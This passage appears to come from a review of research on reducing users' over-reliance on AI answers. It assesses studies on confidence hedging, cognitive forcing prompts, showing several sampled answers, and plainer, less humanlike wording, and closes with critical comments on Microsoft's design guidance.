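Yona and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the model still answers but hedges according to how likely it is to give a different answer if asked again. A model can estimate this more easily than it can estimate whether its answer is correct. But a model that has learned a falsehood well will repeat it every time in confident wording. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and think that only better knowledge will fix them. They may still be the most dangerous errors for users, because the wording gives no sign that the answer is wrong.

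Yona and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and its AUC figures come from earlier studies, several of which tested GPT-4 or older models. Newer models may detect their own limits more accurately. Some research the paper cites found that models that reason at length expressed their confidence more accurately, but other research found that longer reasoning led to more false statements. The paper focuses on models answering from memory. An assistant that searches the web can look up facts missing from its memory, although it still has to determine when to search and which sources are reliable.

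### Making people think first

One remedy that doesn't depend on the model's confidence is a thinking prompt, or "cognitive forcing function", which makes users do some reasoning before they can go on. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts on 214 people who reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing customers' reviews of an app. For each task, the AI showed a plan and a draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to pick the most critical step and predict what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth had no prompt. Everyone then gave feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked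 whether they had found the planted errors.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most (p = 0.008). The assumptions group also wrongly rejected the fewest good drafts, though the groups did not differ significantly on this measure. The assumptions prompt seems to have reduced both kinds of mistake, but it did not differ significantly from having no prompt, so the abstract's claim that it "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong.

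A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, the assumptions prompt more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt (p = 0.002), but Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. The second analysis may have coded accurate feedback as inaccurate and vice versa. That would also explain why it shows people doing better on tasks with errors, when the raw results show them doing worse. If the coding was reversed, the second analysis would be good evidence that the assumptions prompt helps. The researchers would need to check this before anyone relies on either result.

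The prompts did not significantly change how demanding people found the tasks. People thought the what-if question was more helpful, although it was associated with the most over-reliance, so their preferences would have been a poor way to choose between the two prompts.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe an influential study by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which prompting people to consider why an AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, so many users may turn such prompts off if a company lets them.

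### Showing several answers

An LLM can give different answers to the same question because it picks its words partly at random. Users can't see this when a chatbot shows only one answer. Showing several would let them see how consistent the model is without relying on its stated confidence.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all of them postgraduate students, either one GPT-4 answer to a question or ten. One version of the ten-answer display used colours to mark similar parts. The researchers expected several answers to make the AI seem less human and to reduce undue trust. They found no statistically significant effects on trust, perceived humanness or workload, but 19 people are too few to rule out effects large enough to matter.

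In interviews, some participants said they used agreement between the answers as a sign of accuracy. One participant instead thought that varied answers showed how much knowledge the model had, even if some of the facts were false.

Agreement among an AI's answers can mislead users, as one of the study's examples shows. GPT-4 was given a puzzle about which of three girls, Keira, Clarissa and Olive, has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, so she can't have one, and the right answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, and the other two began with Clarissa. A user who went with the majority would have been wrong, though a careful user might have noticed that several of the answers contradicted themselves.

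Ten answers also take longer to read than one. The researchers allowed up to two minutes for one answer and up to four for ten without colours. They didn't measure how often people accepted right and wrong answers, so the study doesn't show whether the extra reading is worthwhile.

### Removing humanlike wording

If friendly or humanlike wording makes people trust an AI too much, plainer wording might help. Zhou and colleagues tested this directly in their trivia game, where people played with two AIs that used the same phrases of confidence, but one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!". The greetings raised ratings of warmth by 33% on average, but reliance by only 1.7%.

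According to the paper's abstract, people rely 30% more on AIs they see as more competent, which is a much larger figure. It comes from comparing users who formed different impressions of the same AI, and people who think an AI is competent have an obvious reason to rely on it. It doesn't mean that removing greetings would reduce reliance by anything close to 30%.

Other comparisons suggest small benefits. Replacing "I" with "the system" made little difference in Cohn and colleagues' experiment. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, a neutral chatbot made people more cautious than a warm one did, but hardly any better at spotting errors. Caution alone could be useful when an error would do serious harm.

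The training that made Ibrahim and colleagues' models warmer also made them less accurate. Avoiding that kind of training would protect users even if it didn't change how much they trusted the models.

### From experiments to advice

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for people who design AI products, cites the experiment by Kim and colleagues and recommends first-person hedges to show that an AI may be wrong. The experiment tested one of the guide's examples, "I'm not sure, but it seems...", but not another, "I am 60% confident that...". The interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that users would read the percentage in several ways, so designers would have to explain what it measures.

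Microsoft also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with their own users. Such a test should count acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, and use hedges based on the product's real confidence. Kim and colleagues assigned hedges at random to isolate the effect of the wording, but in a product, random hedges would flag wrong answers only by chance.
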